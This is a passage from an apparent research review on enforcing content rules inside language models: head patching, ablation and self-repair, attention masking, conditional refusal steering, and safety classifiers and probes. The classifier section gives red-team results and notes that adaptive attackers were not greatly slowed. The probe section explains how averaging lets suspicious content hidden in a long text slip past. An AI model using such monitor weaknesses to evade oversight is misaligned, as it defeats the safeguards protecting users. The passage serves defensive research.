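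The second test is decodability, or whether a simple classifier can identify the kind of prompt from the heads' activations. The classifier did so with 76 to 93% accuracy. But it did about as well with random heads from the same layers, so a good score on this test is no reason to single out the chosen heads.

For the third, same-prompt repair, Quirke switched a head off and then restored its normal activation at some of the tokens:

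recovery = (damage without the head − damage left after restoring it) / damage without the head

A recovery of 1 means that restoring the head's activation repairs all of the damage. If restoring it over the prompt is enough, the model needs the head while it processes the question. If restoring it works only over the answer, the head contributes later. This was the case for the head that mattered most for arithmetic in Qwen, which had a recovery of 0.02 over the prompt and 1.00 over the answer.

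Cross-prompt transfer is the fourth and hardest test. Quirke copied a head's activation from a prompt that requires one computation, such as adding hours, into a matched prompt that requires another, such as subtracting them. If the activation carries the computation, the model should now add. Quirke compared this with patches from prompts that required the same computation as the destination, or that had the same answer but required a different computation. Quirke also restored a prompt's own activation to check that patching itself did no harm, and used random patches of equal size to measure the effect of any disturbance that large.

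The clock-time prompts in Qwen show why a patch needs to be compared with a control. Switching off five heads cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of what it had been, and did much less damage to other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which makes the answer about 3.4 times as likely. The control showed that the patch had brought over general context rather than addition. A source prompt that asked for the same computation as the destination raised the log-probability by 1.338, making the answer about 3.8 times as likely, and unrelated wrong answers became more likely as well.

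In the main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads repaired at least 70% of the damage when restored over the prompt, but none of them transferred a computation. One Mistral head repaired all the damage on date questions, yet moving its activation to another prompt changed the log-probability of the source answer by only 0.001. Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, covering every model and every kind of computation.

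In a further experiment, Quirke used problems of the form (a ± b) × c and steered with a direction in Qwen's residual stream rather than a head. The direction was the average difference between problems with a plus and problems with a minus, which a classifier could easily tell apart. Adding it while the model wrote its answer never produced the result of the other operation, in 0 of 32 trials each way, though the true rate could still be as high as 10.9% with that many trials. The result was the same for (a ± b) + c. In the multiplication problems, steering one of the two ways hardly changed the output, so the null result for that half is weaker evidence.

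A failure to transfer means little unless the method can detect a successful transfer, and Quirke's checks on this had mixed results. Adding a known function vector to prompts that left the task open raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Quirke also trained a tiny transformer three times on addition and subtraction. In one run, it formed a compact state that could overrule the instruction in the prompt. Adding the right direction raised the rate of overruling from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random direction. Neither check shows that the method would detect an attention head in a real model whose activation can overrule an explicit instruction, and Quirke doesn't rule out that such heads exist.

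### Why filter heads transferred when Quirke's heads did not

Unlike those checks, the filter-head experiments show patched attention heads in a real model overriding an explicit instruction. The two studies differ in too many ways for their results to contradict each other.

| | Sen Sharma and colleagues | Quirke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they moved | Query states | Head activations |
| Task | Selecting from a list | Arithmetic, comparison, digits, dates, times |
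| Models | Mainly 70B, also 8B to 27B | 7B to 8B |
| How they chose heads | Joint search for heads whose queries transfer | Damage after removal |
| Heads moved together | 79 in the main experiment | 1 to 5 |
| Controls | Random heads, other known types, source lists without an answer, swapped keys | Same computation, same answer, same prompt, random patches |

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because filter heads also redirect the choice in Llama-8B and Gemma-9B. Whether the researchers patched queries or outputs probably matters more. A query only determines what a head attends to, so after the patch the head still retrieves its content from the new list, whereas a patched output already contains content from the old prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues also got less clear results when they patched the outputs of filter heads.

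The choice of heads also matters, because a search for heads whose queries transfer is much more likely to find such heads than a search for heads whose removal harms performance. Quirke's heads may be necessary for other reasons, such as keeping track of the context or supporting the answer once the model has computed it.

Nobody has applied Quirke's strictest controls to the filter heads. For the fruit example, the same-computation control would take a query from another prompt that asks for a vehicle. The patched model should still choose the scooter, and any change would show how much the patch disturbs selection in general. The existing score already partly addresses this concern, since general context from the source prompt should not favour the one fruit on a new list. The control would be more informative for nationality, where the patch fails about half the time for unclear reasons.

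### Why removing a head can have little effect

Other parts of a network can make up for a head that is switched off, and this effect, called self-repair, can be large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Replacing the outputs of five of these heads with their averages removed between 3.6% (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of the gain that the heads are supposed to provide, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 443 of the 1,024 heads eliminated 97.1% of the gain, while removing 443 of the other heads eliminated 2.9%.

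Switching off fewer than 2% of Llama-70B's heads is enough to break selection when the question comes last. Either the model has little backup for this way of selecting, or the joint search found the backup heads along with the main ones.

The usual picture of self-repair is that spare components switch on when the main ones fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent spares were active all along, pushing against the main component. Removing the main component changes the signal they respond to, so they push less. They tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution E of other components to the right verdict:

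E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they take the value for the opposite verdict. The paper calls a component that works against the main neurons a counterweight, and its slope γ is negative. If a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3, it contributes −2 in a normal run and +1 when the signal is gone. A researcher who saw only the ablation might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule in both runs.

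The formula also helps to explain why different ablations give different results. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones, so the midpoint is 3. On a true statement, setting the neuron to 2 fully reverses its signal. Setting it to 0, the usual way to ablate a neuron, puts it three times as far below the midpoint. In the paper's units, this is λ = −3, whereas a neutral removal would be λ = 0. Zero ablation can therefore add a strong signal for the wrong answer.

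The main neurons could influence 81 components. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. These results come from one task, with the answer read at a single token, and the components were chosen because their effect on words such as "true" and "false" was easy to interpret. In GPT-2 Small, on a task about names, the intervention could reach ten heads. Seven of them followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights.

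*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from the small model Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less, as the counterweight account would predict. But cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads didn't reproduce the backup response, so the backup heads must be reacting at least partly to changes elsewhere in the network.

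Because of self-repair, someone trying to enforce a content rule may change one head without changing the model's choice. An ablation can also mislead an auditor by making a component that normally opposes a preference look like the source of that preference.

### When a successful patch is misleading

Patching can also mislead when it succeeds. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the classic example, a small network with three hidden units. The first copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would change the output. The third copies the input and produces the output.

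Suppose the three units have output weights of 0, 2 and 1. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3. Suppose we then patch only the direction that mixes the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from the second run into the first. The runs differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of this difference along the patched direction is (1, 1, 0). The patched state is therefore (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. This matches the second run's output exactly, which wrongly suggests that the direction carries the input's effect. In normal runs neither of its units influences the output, because the first has an output weight of 0 and the second is inactive. The patch changes the output only because it uses variation in the first unit to activate the second.

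One way to detect the illusion is to remove the part of the direction that has no downstream effect and check whether the patch still works. Here, only the second unit remains, and its value is the same in both runs, so the patch does nothing.

Researchers often train an algorithm to find the direction that best carries a concept, and patching this direction can change the output more than patching the whole state that contains it. In one published case, a direction for sentiment scored 109.8%, while the whole state scored 100%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the small network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by 2, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by −2, and the third unit changes it by 2. These add up to 2, the effect of the whole state. So a part can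 have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state changes the output in the opposite direction.

A training objective that always rewards a larger effect tends to pick such parts. A single direction trained this way in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's verdict on a film review about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction instead to match the natural effect removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether dormant pathways explain the original illusion, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

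This problem affects the main filter-head results less, because those experiments move whole queries rather than learned directions inside them. But the search for the 79 heads favored a larger lead for the target item, so the patch may have a bigger effect than these heads have in normal use. Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute the poorer transfer with extra heads or late-layer components to noise. The extra components might instead be ones that normally weaken the choice, although Tanyel and Ayvaz's proof concerns parts of one state and doesn't strictly cover heads in different layers. Patching the queries of every head would give a comparison without a search.

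### Whether heads keep their roles

A head that holds a rule in a fixed template may do other things on other inputs. Luger and colleagues found an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three unrelated functions. It measures the width of lines, joins the pieces of long words, and joins the two halves of years such as 1776. Editing such a head to change one function could affect the others.

Another head in the same model works much like the reversed query in the earlier toy example, which turned attention away from fruit. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in a certain country, although one isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's query for a country points away from the keys of that country's own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47)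 and is unrelated to the keys of cities elsewhere (+0.01). The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, where some of the examples that activated the head had nothing to do with places and others had no odd one out.

According to *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), the set of heads that copy information from the text changes as a model writes its answer, and other heads can't replace the ones active at a given step. This is another reason to doubt that a patch tested only on the first token of an answer would work on later tokens.

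Retraining a model can change its heads even if the design and the data stay the same. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small transformers of 26 designs repeatedly from different random starts. For each head, they looked for the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of the other versions. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers, where filter heads are most common, were generally the least stable. The largest of these models had 124 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth of Llama-70B, so the result may not carry over to it. The similarity scores are also based on attention patterns, and two heads with different patterns might still do the same job.

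Models seem to differ less in which tasks are fragile than in how they do them. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues studied the heads that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters use to extract facts from company filings. They removed the heads for one task at a time and measured the damage to all eight tasks. The amount of damage caused by removing each task's heads in one model explained only 2 to 15% of the variation in another. The amount of damage each task suffered was more consistent, with 18 to 59% of the variation shared between models.

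Some of this disagreement may come from the methods. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), two ways of detecting retrieval heads shared only 22% of the heads they found in a Qwen model and 47% in OLMo. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles to heads from their attention patterns, and 77 to 87% of the labels stayed the same when it repeated the procedure on new samples. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7 to 35% of the labels.

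Sen Sharma and colleagues found heads with the same function in all four models they studied, so filter heads aren't specific to one training run. But an operator who updates a model would probably have to find the heads again and repeat the tests. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more stable than individual heads across retrained models. If that also holds in large models, match flags might be easier to find again after an update, because the model stores them in the residual stream.

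## Experiments in enforcing a content rule from inside the model

The patches in Llama-70B swapped one request for another, but an edit that enforces a content rule has to keep the user's request and add an exclusion to it. For example, if a user asks a shop's assistant for a snack and the operator has banned nuts, the model should look for a snack without nuts. The exclusion has to hold throughout a long answer, not just at its first word. If every snack on the list contains nuts, the model should answer that nothing qualifies instead of recommending something that isn't a snack, such as a kettle.

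Sen Sharma and colleagues' filter-head experiments measured little of what enforcing a content rule involves. They tested an either-or rule, but it still replaced the request in the prompt, and for negated rules they give only attention plots. They scored only the first token of each answer. Every list they patched a rule into contained an item that fitted the rule, so the model never had to answer that no item did.

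### Subtracting a ban from a query

A toy example shows how subtracting a ban from the user's query could go wrong. Suppose that a head's queries and keys have three coordinates, standing for "fruit", "vehicle" and "choking hazard for toddlers", and that the operator has banned choking hazards. Peach has the key (2, 0, 0.5), cherry (2, 0, 2) and scooter (0, 2, 0). The peach has a little of the banned property because of its stone. The user asks for fruit, and the operator subtracts the ban with strength β:

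(q_user − βq_ban)·k = q_user·k − β(q_ban·k)

Here q_user is (2, 0, 0) and q_ban is (0, 0, 1). Dividing the match scores by √3 and applying softmax gives these attention weights:

| β | Query | Peach | Cherry | Scooter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (2, 0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 2 | (2, 0, −2) | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | (2, 0, −4) | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 8 | (2, 0, −8) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

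With β = 2, the ban moves most of the cherry's attention to the peach. With β = 4, the cherry gets almost no attention, but the scooter's share rises to 0.23, even though the request was not for a vehicle. The peach's score is 4 − β/2, the cherry's is 4 − 2β and the scooter's is always 0, so the cherry's score falls to the scooter's at β = 2 and the peach's at β = 8. An operator would have to choose a strength between these two values of β, which would be different for another list.

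The example cannot represent "nothing qualifies", because the attention weights always add up to one. If the list contains only the cherry and the scooter, β = 4 gives the scooter 0.91 of the attention. A real head could attend to a token with no content, such as the start-of-text marker, but other components would then have to turn this into an answer like "none of these".

These are invented numbers, so the example illustrates a risk and is not a result.

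### Blocking what a head can read

Instead of changing the query, an operator could stop the heads from reading the banned items. Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, did something similar to improve summaries. They used BART, an older kind of model in which one half reads the article and the other half writes the summary. They added a mask m to the attention heads through which the writing half consults the article:

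softmax(qKᵀ/√d + m)

The mask is 0 for the words that a head may read and −∞ for the rest. Since e to the power of −∞ is zero, a blocked word gets no attention. In the toy example, masking the cherry would give the peach 0.91 of the attention and the scooter 0.09, which is better than subtraction achieves at any strength.

Cao and Wang trained a separate model to decide which words to block. It tagged the words that belonged in a summary, so the tagger contained the rule and the attention heads only applied it. To choose which heads to mask, they first tested masking with ideal tags, made by comparing each article with its reference summary. Masking worked best in the top layer, with 15 of its 16 heads masked together. The gain from masking all the heads in a layer differed from the sum of the gains from masking each one, so the heads don't seem to select independently.

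Masking with the trained tagger improved the summaries modestly. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, rose from 44.19 to 45.54 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 53.00 to 53.52 on New York Times articles. There was no clear gain on XSum, a dataset whose summaries reuse less of the article's wording. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries found the masked version more informative in 36.0% of their ratings and the normal version in 19.3%, but they agreed only weakly with one another.

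Cao and Wang adapted a summariser to a new kind of text by training only a new tagger. The summariser had been trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and it scored 31.11 on New York Times articles. Masking with a tagger trained on 10,000 New York Times examples raised the score to 34.98, and using all 589,000 examples raised it only to 35.13. An operator might likewise be able to add a content rule by training a small tagger and leaving the main model unchanged.

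This experiment comes closest to enforcing a rule through attention, but Cao and Wang wanted to get good content in and didn't measure how often blocked content got through. Blocked content could get through the heads that remain unmasked, or through the representation of a permitted word, which may contain information about a blocked word near it. A current chat model also attends to the answer it has written so far, so the mask would have to cover any banned item already mentioned there.

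### Editing what heads write

A head's output is another place to intervene. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that specialise in a concept, then reversed or amplified those heads' outputs. They started from a list of words, such as country names. For each head, they collected outputs over many prompts and calculated how much of the variation in them could be explained by the model's output vectors for those words. They edited the heads with the highest shares.

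The edit multiplies a head's contribution a by a number α before the model adds it to the residual stream. Setting α = −1 changes the total by −2a, which is twice the direct effect of switching the head off. A head that normally raises the logit of "red" by 1 would then lower that logit by 1. An operator could make this permanent by reversing the sign of the head's output matrix.

In Mistral-7B, reversing 8 heads (0.8% of the total) noticeably reduced the model's score on trivia questions whose answer is a country. The score on other questions fell more gradually, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect on either score. The heads therefore matter more for countries than for other answers. Reversing them is still far from enforcing a content rule, because a wrong answer to a question about a country also lowers the score.

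The tests on toxic text are closer to what an operator would want. Basile and colleagues used two sets of prompts that tend to draw offensive replies from models, one taken from the web and one written for the purpose. A separate classifier judged the replies. The table shows the number of toxic replies as a fraction of the number without any edit.

| Heads reversed | Web prompts, chosen heads | Web prompts, random heads | Written prompts, chosen heads | Written prompts, random heads |
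| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The comparison with random heads shows that the choice of heads matters. Toxic words that the researchers had held back when choosing the heads also became rarer, so the edit affected more than the words on the list. But even in the best case about half of the toxic replies remained, which is too many for a rule that an operator needs to enforce.

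Image captions gave the cleanest result. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes pictures, reversing the outputs of 16 attention heads removed almost all colour words. One caption changed from "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Caption quality, by a standard measure, stayed above 80% of its original value. The same method worked for words about feelings and quantities. Multiplying the outputs by 5 instead increased each kind of word, by more than 60% with 32 heads.

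Editing a few heads can therefore keep a kind of content out of a whole sentence while the model continues its task. However, the edit only suppresses vocabulary. A caption without "pink" still describes the same dog, whereas the rule against nuts requires the model to choose a different snack. The edit also applies to every prompt, which Basile and colleagues list as a limitation. A user who asked what colour the sweater was would presumably get a worse answer.

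An edit can also depend on what came earlier in the text. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, built a small circuit that does this in a 12-layer model with the design of GPT-2 small. An attention head marks a chosen token, and a feed-forward unit two layers above it reads the mark, so the unit's edit takes effect only where the token has appeared earlier. Oskin also installed a new association in one unused unit, without any condition. This moved the target word from 578th to first among the model's predictions and raised the model's loss on other text by a quarter of a percent.

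The mark resembles a match flag, except that a person designed it. However, it indicates only that one particular token has appeared, while a rule against nuts would need a mark for anything that contains them. Oskin also found that an edit in the last third of the network kept up to 80% of its direction by the output, compared with about 10% for an edit before the second layer.

### Steering only when a condition holds

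Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed a method for rules of the form "if the request is about this, refuse". Ordinary steering towards refusal makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Their method uses a behaviour vector v, which pushes the model towards refusing, and a condition vector c, which detects the kind of request:

h′ = h + f·αv

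The switch f is 1 if the activation h is similar enough to c and 0 otherwise. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between h and its projection onto c. For example, if c is (1, 0), the activation (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.95 and (1, 3) has 0.32, so a threshold of 0.5 would turn steering on only for (3, 1). In practice, Lee and colleagues apply another function to the projection and search for the layer and threshold that best separate the two kinds of request. They also use the search to choose whether to steer above or below the threshold.

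The condition vector for harmful requests came from 4,050 machine-written examples in 45 categories, paired with harmless instructions. It was then tested on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
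| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The selectivity is impressive for a method that doesn't train the model. For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had trained to be safe, refused 88.4% of the harmful requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones. But even a small error rate on harmless requests matters when harmful ones are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, a model with Qwen's rates would correctly refuse about 91 of them and wrongly refuse about 218 of the other 9,900, so most of its refusals would be mistakes.

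The method handles "or" and "not", which the filter-head experiments left partly untested. For "or", the model refuses if any of several condition vectors matches. For "not", the method reverses the threshold test, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. This also worked for kinds of request absent from the training data, such as gambling and financial advice. It worked better when the permitted topic was clearly distinct from the others. Rules could also interfere with one another, since removing refusals for one topic while adding them for another tended to weaken the added refusals.

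However, the condition applies to a whole request, and Lee and colleagues enforce only refusal. With a rule against nuts, the assistant would either refuse a question about snacks or answer it as if the rule didn't exist. Getting it to pick a snack without nuts would require applying the condition to each item and changing the model's choice instead of pushing it to refuse.

Later methods make the intervention more selective. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) replaces the on-off switch with a strength that depends on the input. The adaptive version of *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates an activation only if it already points towards the target feature. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a method called SADI that changes only the entries of a head's output that differ most between contrasting examples. *GAPS* (2026) goes further and selects which neurons to steer at each step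 of the answer, which would suit a long answer in which only a few words touch on the banned subject. All of these methods control when an activation is changed, which differs from applying a yes-or-no test to each item on a list.

### Asking in the prompt, and training

The simplest way to enforce a rule is to state it in the prompt, as in "recommend a snack, but nothing with nuts". *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) and a range of steering methods, using 500 concepts and two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to work a concept into the answer to an unrelated request. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that is full of the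 concept but ignores the request gets 0.

Wu and colleagues also measured, by AUROC, how well the methods detect a concept in a text.

| Method | Detecting a concept | Adding it to an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | – | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
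| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was clearly the best way to add a concept, and its lead grew with model size. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier evidence that a direction good for reading can be poor for steering. Increasing the steering strength didn't help, because with every method it made the model follow the request less well.

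Researchers have since disputed parts of this picture. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that steering with these features performs nearly as well as LoRA, the weakest of the three kinds of fine-tuning, if people use labelled examples to choose and name the features. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) counted results from 24 papers and found that methods working on activations or weights beat prompting in 75% of comparisons. Many of those papers presumably introduced their own methods, which gave the researchers less reason to look for the best possible prompt. The survey also notes that prompting did better in AxBench for concrete content, which most content rules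 are about.

The AxBench scores are for adding a concept, whereas a content rule leaves one out. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tested both. Their method, RePS, trains one direction w to do two jobs. Adding w should make the model prefer an answer with the concept, and removing it should make the model prefer an answer without. The removal step works like amnesic probing, but it changes only activations that point towards the concept:

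h′ = h − (max(0, h·w)/‖w‖²)w

If w is (1, 0), for example, the state (−3, 1) stays as it is, so the edit needs no separate condition.

RePS beat earlier training methods at adding concepts in models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and narrowed the gap with prompting, which still worked better. For suppression, it matched ordinary training of the same kind of edit on Gemma-2 models and did better on the larger Gemma-3 models. It also resisted jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, where a written instruction failed. This resistance is the best evidence for using an internal rule instead of a written one. A user can argue against an instruction in the prompt or tell the model to ignore it, but a change to the activations doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

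Lee and colleagues also found that steering beat prompting in most cases when they restricted a model to one topic. But their models were small and are now old, and newer models follow instructions much better. A written instruction can also already express everything in the snack example, including what to say if nothing qualifies, and anyone can read and change it.

### Checking from outside

An operator can also block unwanted text before it reaches the user, without changing the model's choices. Anthropic does this with classifiers, separate models that read conversations and block dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

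*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both figures. One change was to judge the answer together with the request, since a harmless-looking answer may mean something else in context. Paid testers trying to defeat the safeguards found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. The rate roughly halved, though the counts are small. The other change was to check conversations in stages. In the final system, a linear probe on the model's own activations screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go on to a larger classifier that works together with a probe. In a trial on real traffic that didn't affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations. It used about a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that judged answers in context. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody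 found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

Google has also deployed probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes can match a language model used as a classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost, because they reuse activations the main model already computes. In the combined system, the probe classifies the clear cases, and a language model classifies the uncertain ones, which can be fewer than 10% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either one alone, although the margins of error were wide.

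Long texts caused the most trouble, and a content rule in a long answer would face the same difficulty. Suppose that a probe gives each suspicious token a score of 5 and each ordinary token −1, and that it flags a text with a positive average. Ten suspicious tokens in a 20-token message give an average of 2. The same ten tokens in a 10,000-token document give −0.99, and the probe misses them. Taking the highest score instead would catch them, but then a single odd token could flag a harmless document. One of Kramár and colleagues' solutions averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. In the example, the suspicious passage would score 5 and a lone odd token −0.4. (The real version also weights the tokens.)

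These probes didn't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them, and Kramár and colleagues tested them only on users' requests, not on the model's answers. But developers have run classifiers and probes at scale, and nobody seems to have done that with edits to filter heads.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a way to improve such probes. It adds a 29-token instruction after the user's message, in a side branch, telling the model to classify the text, and reads the activation at the end of the instruction. Even an instruction with a meaningless criterion helped the probe rank malicious messages above harmless ones. Naming the real criterion helped it catch more malicious messages at a low false-alarm rate. The instruction comes after the text, just as the question came after the list when filter heads worked best, so filter heads may contribute to the improvement.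 This is a guess, since the experiment didn't look at individual heads.

Detecting a problem and blocking the answer also avoids the hardest part of steering, which is getting the model to give a correct answer instead. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied probes that could predict, before a model wrote its first word, that it was about to state something false. Steering along the probes' directions failed to correct the answers in all seven models tested. The paper recommends using such probes to block an answer or to make the model look something up first.

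### Where an internal rule could be worth the trouble

If the check blocks an answer, the user gets no snack suggestion. The operator could have the model retry until an answer passes, but this takes time and may never succeed. An edit that steered the model's choice would produce a permitted snack on the first attempt. It would take up no room in the prompt, and the RePS results suggest that users would find it harder to override.

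For a list, however, the operator can get the same result more easily by checking each item with a classifier and deleting the forbidden ones before the model sees the list. The user's request stays the same, every remaining item is permitted, and an empty list means that nothing qualifies. This does in plain text what Cao and Wang did with a mask, and it also keeps the banned items out of the rest of the network. It needs no access to the model's weights, and an update to the model doesn't break it.

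Deleting banned items from the prompt doesn't work if the model recalls them from memory, as it does when someone asks for snack ideas without giving a list. An internal rule would be most useful there, but the filter-head experiments all used items in the prompt. Nobody has shown that the same heads apply a predicate to items the model has yet to recall. Editing filter heads may be easier to justify for running text, such as a long product review or a set of contract terms, where a banned item is hard to cut without damaging the sentences around it. A fair test would give the same texts to an edited model, a model with a written instruction, and a model with a classifier, and would count wrongly excluded items as well as banned ones that got through.

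## Measurements of side effects and reliability

An edit can enforce a content rule and still damage the model in other ways. For example, an edit that stops a shopping assistant from suggesting nuts might also make it worse at adding up prices or more likely to agree with whatever a customer says. The edit also has to work on nearly every prompt, because a rule that holds only on average will still let banned items through. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from steering vectors, not from edits to individual heads.

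### Steering one behaviour and measuring the others

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, using humour, adding security checks to code and refusing risky requests. They steered three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) towards one behaviour at a time and measured how the others changed. They built each steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one encouraging the behaviour and the other suppressing it, and added the vector at every token in one middle layer.

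Some vectors didn't reliably change even the behaviour they were meant to change. The researchers left these vectors out, which gave them 52 behaviours to steer in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen, but they still measured side effects on the behaviours they didn't steer.

A behaviour can appear only if the prompt gives it a chance, and a request to fix some code says little about empathy. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, including vague requests, coding problems, angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions. For each prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths, within the widest range that kept the text coherent. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt:

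slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Suppose the steering strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for initiative are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The least-squares slope of score against strength is 1.7/10 = 0.17 points per unit of strength, or 0.68 points over the whole range. The average slope over all 96 prompts is one entry in a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Building the matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

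An entry counts as a side effect if its average slope is further from zero than variation between prompts can explain, after correcting for testing thousands of entries. By this standard, 33 to 50% of the pairs have a side effect, depending on the model. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average.

Most of these changes are small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, but some are large. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. The matrix includes every change, harmful or not, and an operator who wanted shorter answers might want fewer examples.

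Several controls suggest that the effects are real. In a small test, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. When the researchers built the matrix twice, from separate halves of the prompts, the entries ranked similarly in both versions, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. Scores from a second judge model, from another family, agreed closely with those from the first (0.93).

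The check against human judgement is weaker. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the most important behaviours, and only four met a preset standard for agreement between those ratings and the judge's. Two judge models could, for instance, make the same mistake about what counts as initiative. The matrix is therefore better evidence that steering has widespread effects than of exactly what those effects are.

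A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It runs from brief, minimal answers to initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching. Much of the effect of steering, whatever its aim, is to make a model elaborate more or less. The pattern remains after an adjustment for length, so it isn't just a result of the judge giving longer answers higher scores. The list of behaviours doesn't seem to create it either, because the strongest pattern in the unsteered models' answers explains only 8.6 to 10.0% of the variance. But removing the main pattern from the data leaves about half of the significant side effects largely unchanged, so a check on answer length and style would miss many of them.

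### Predicting side effects without steering

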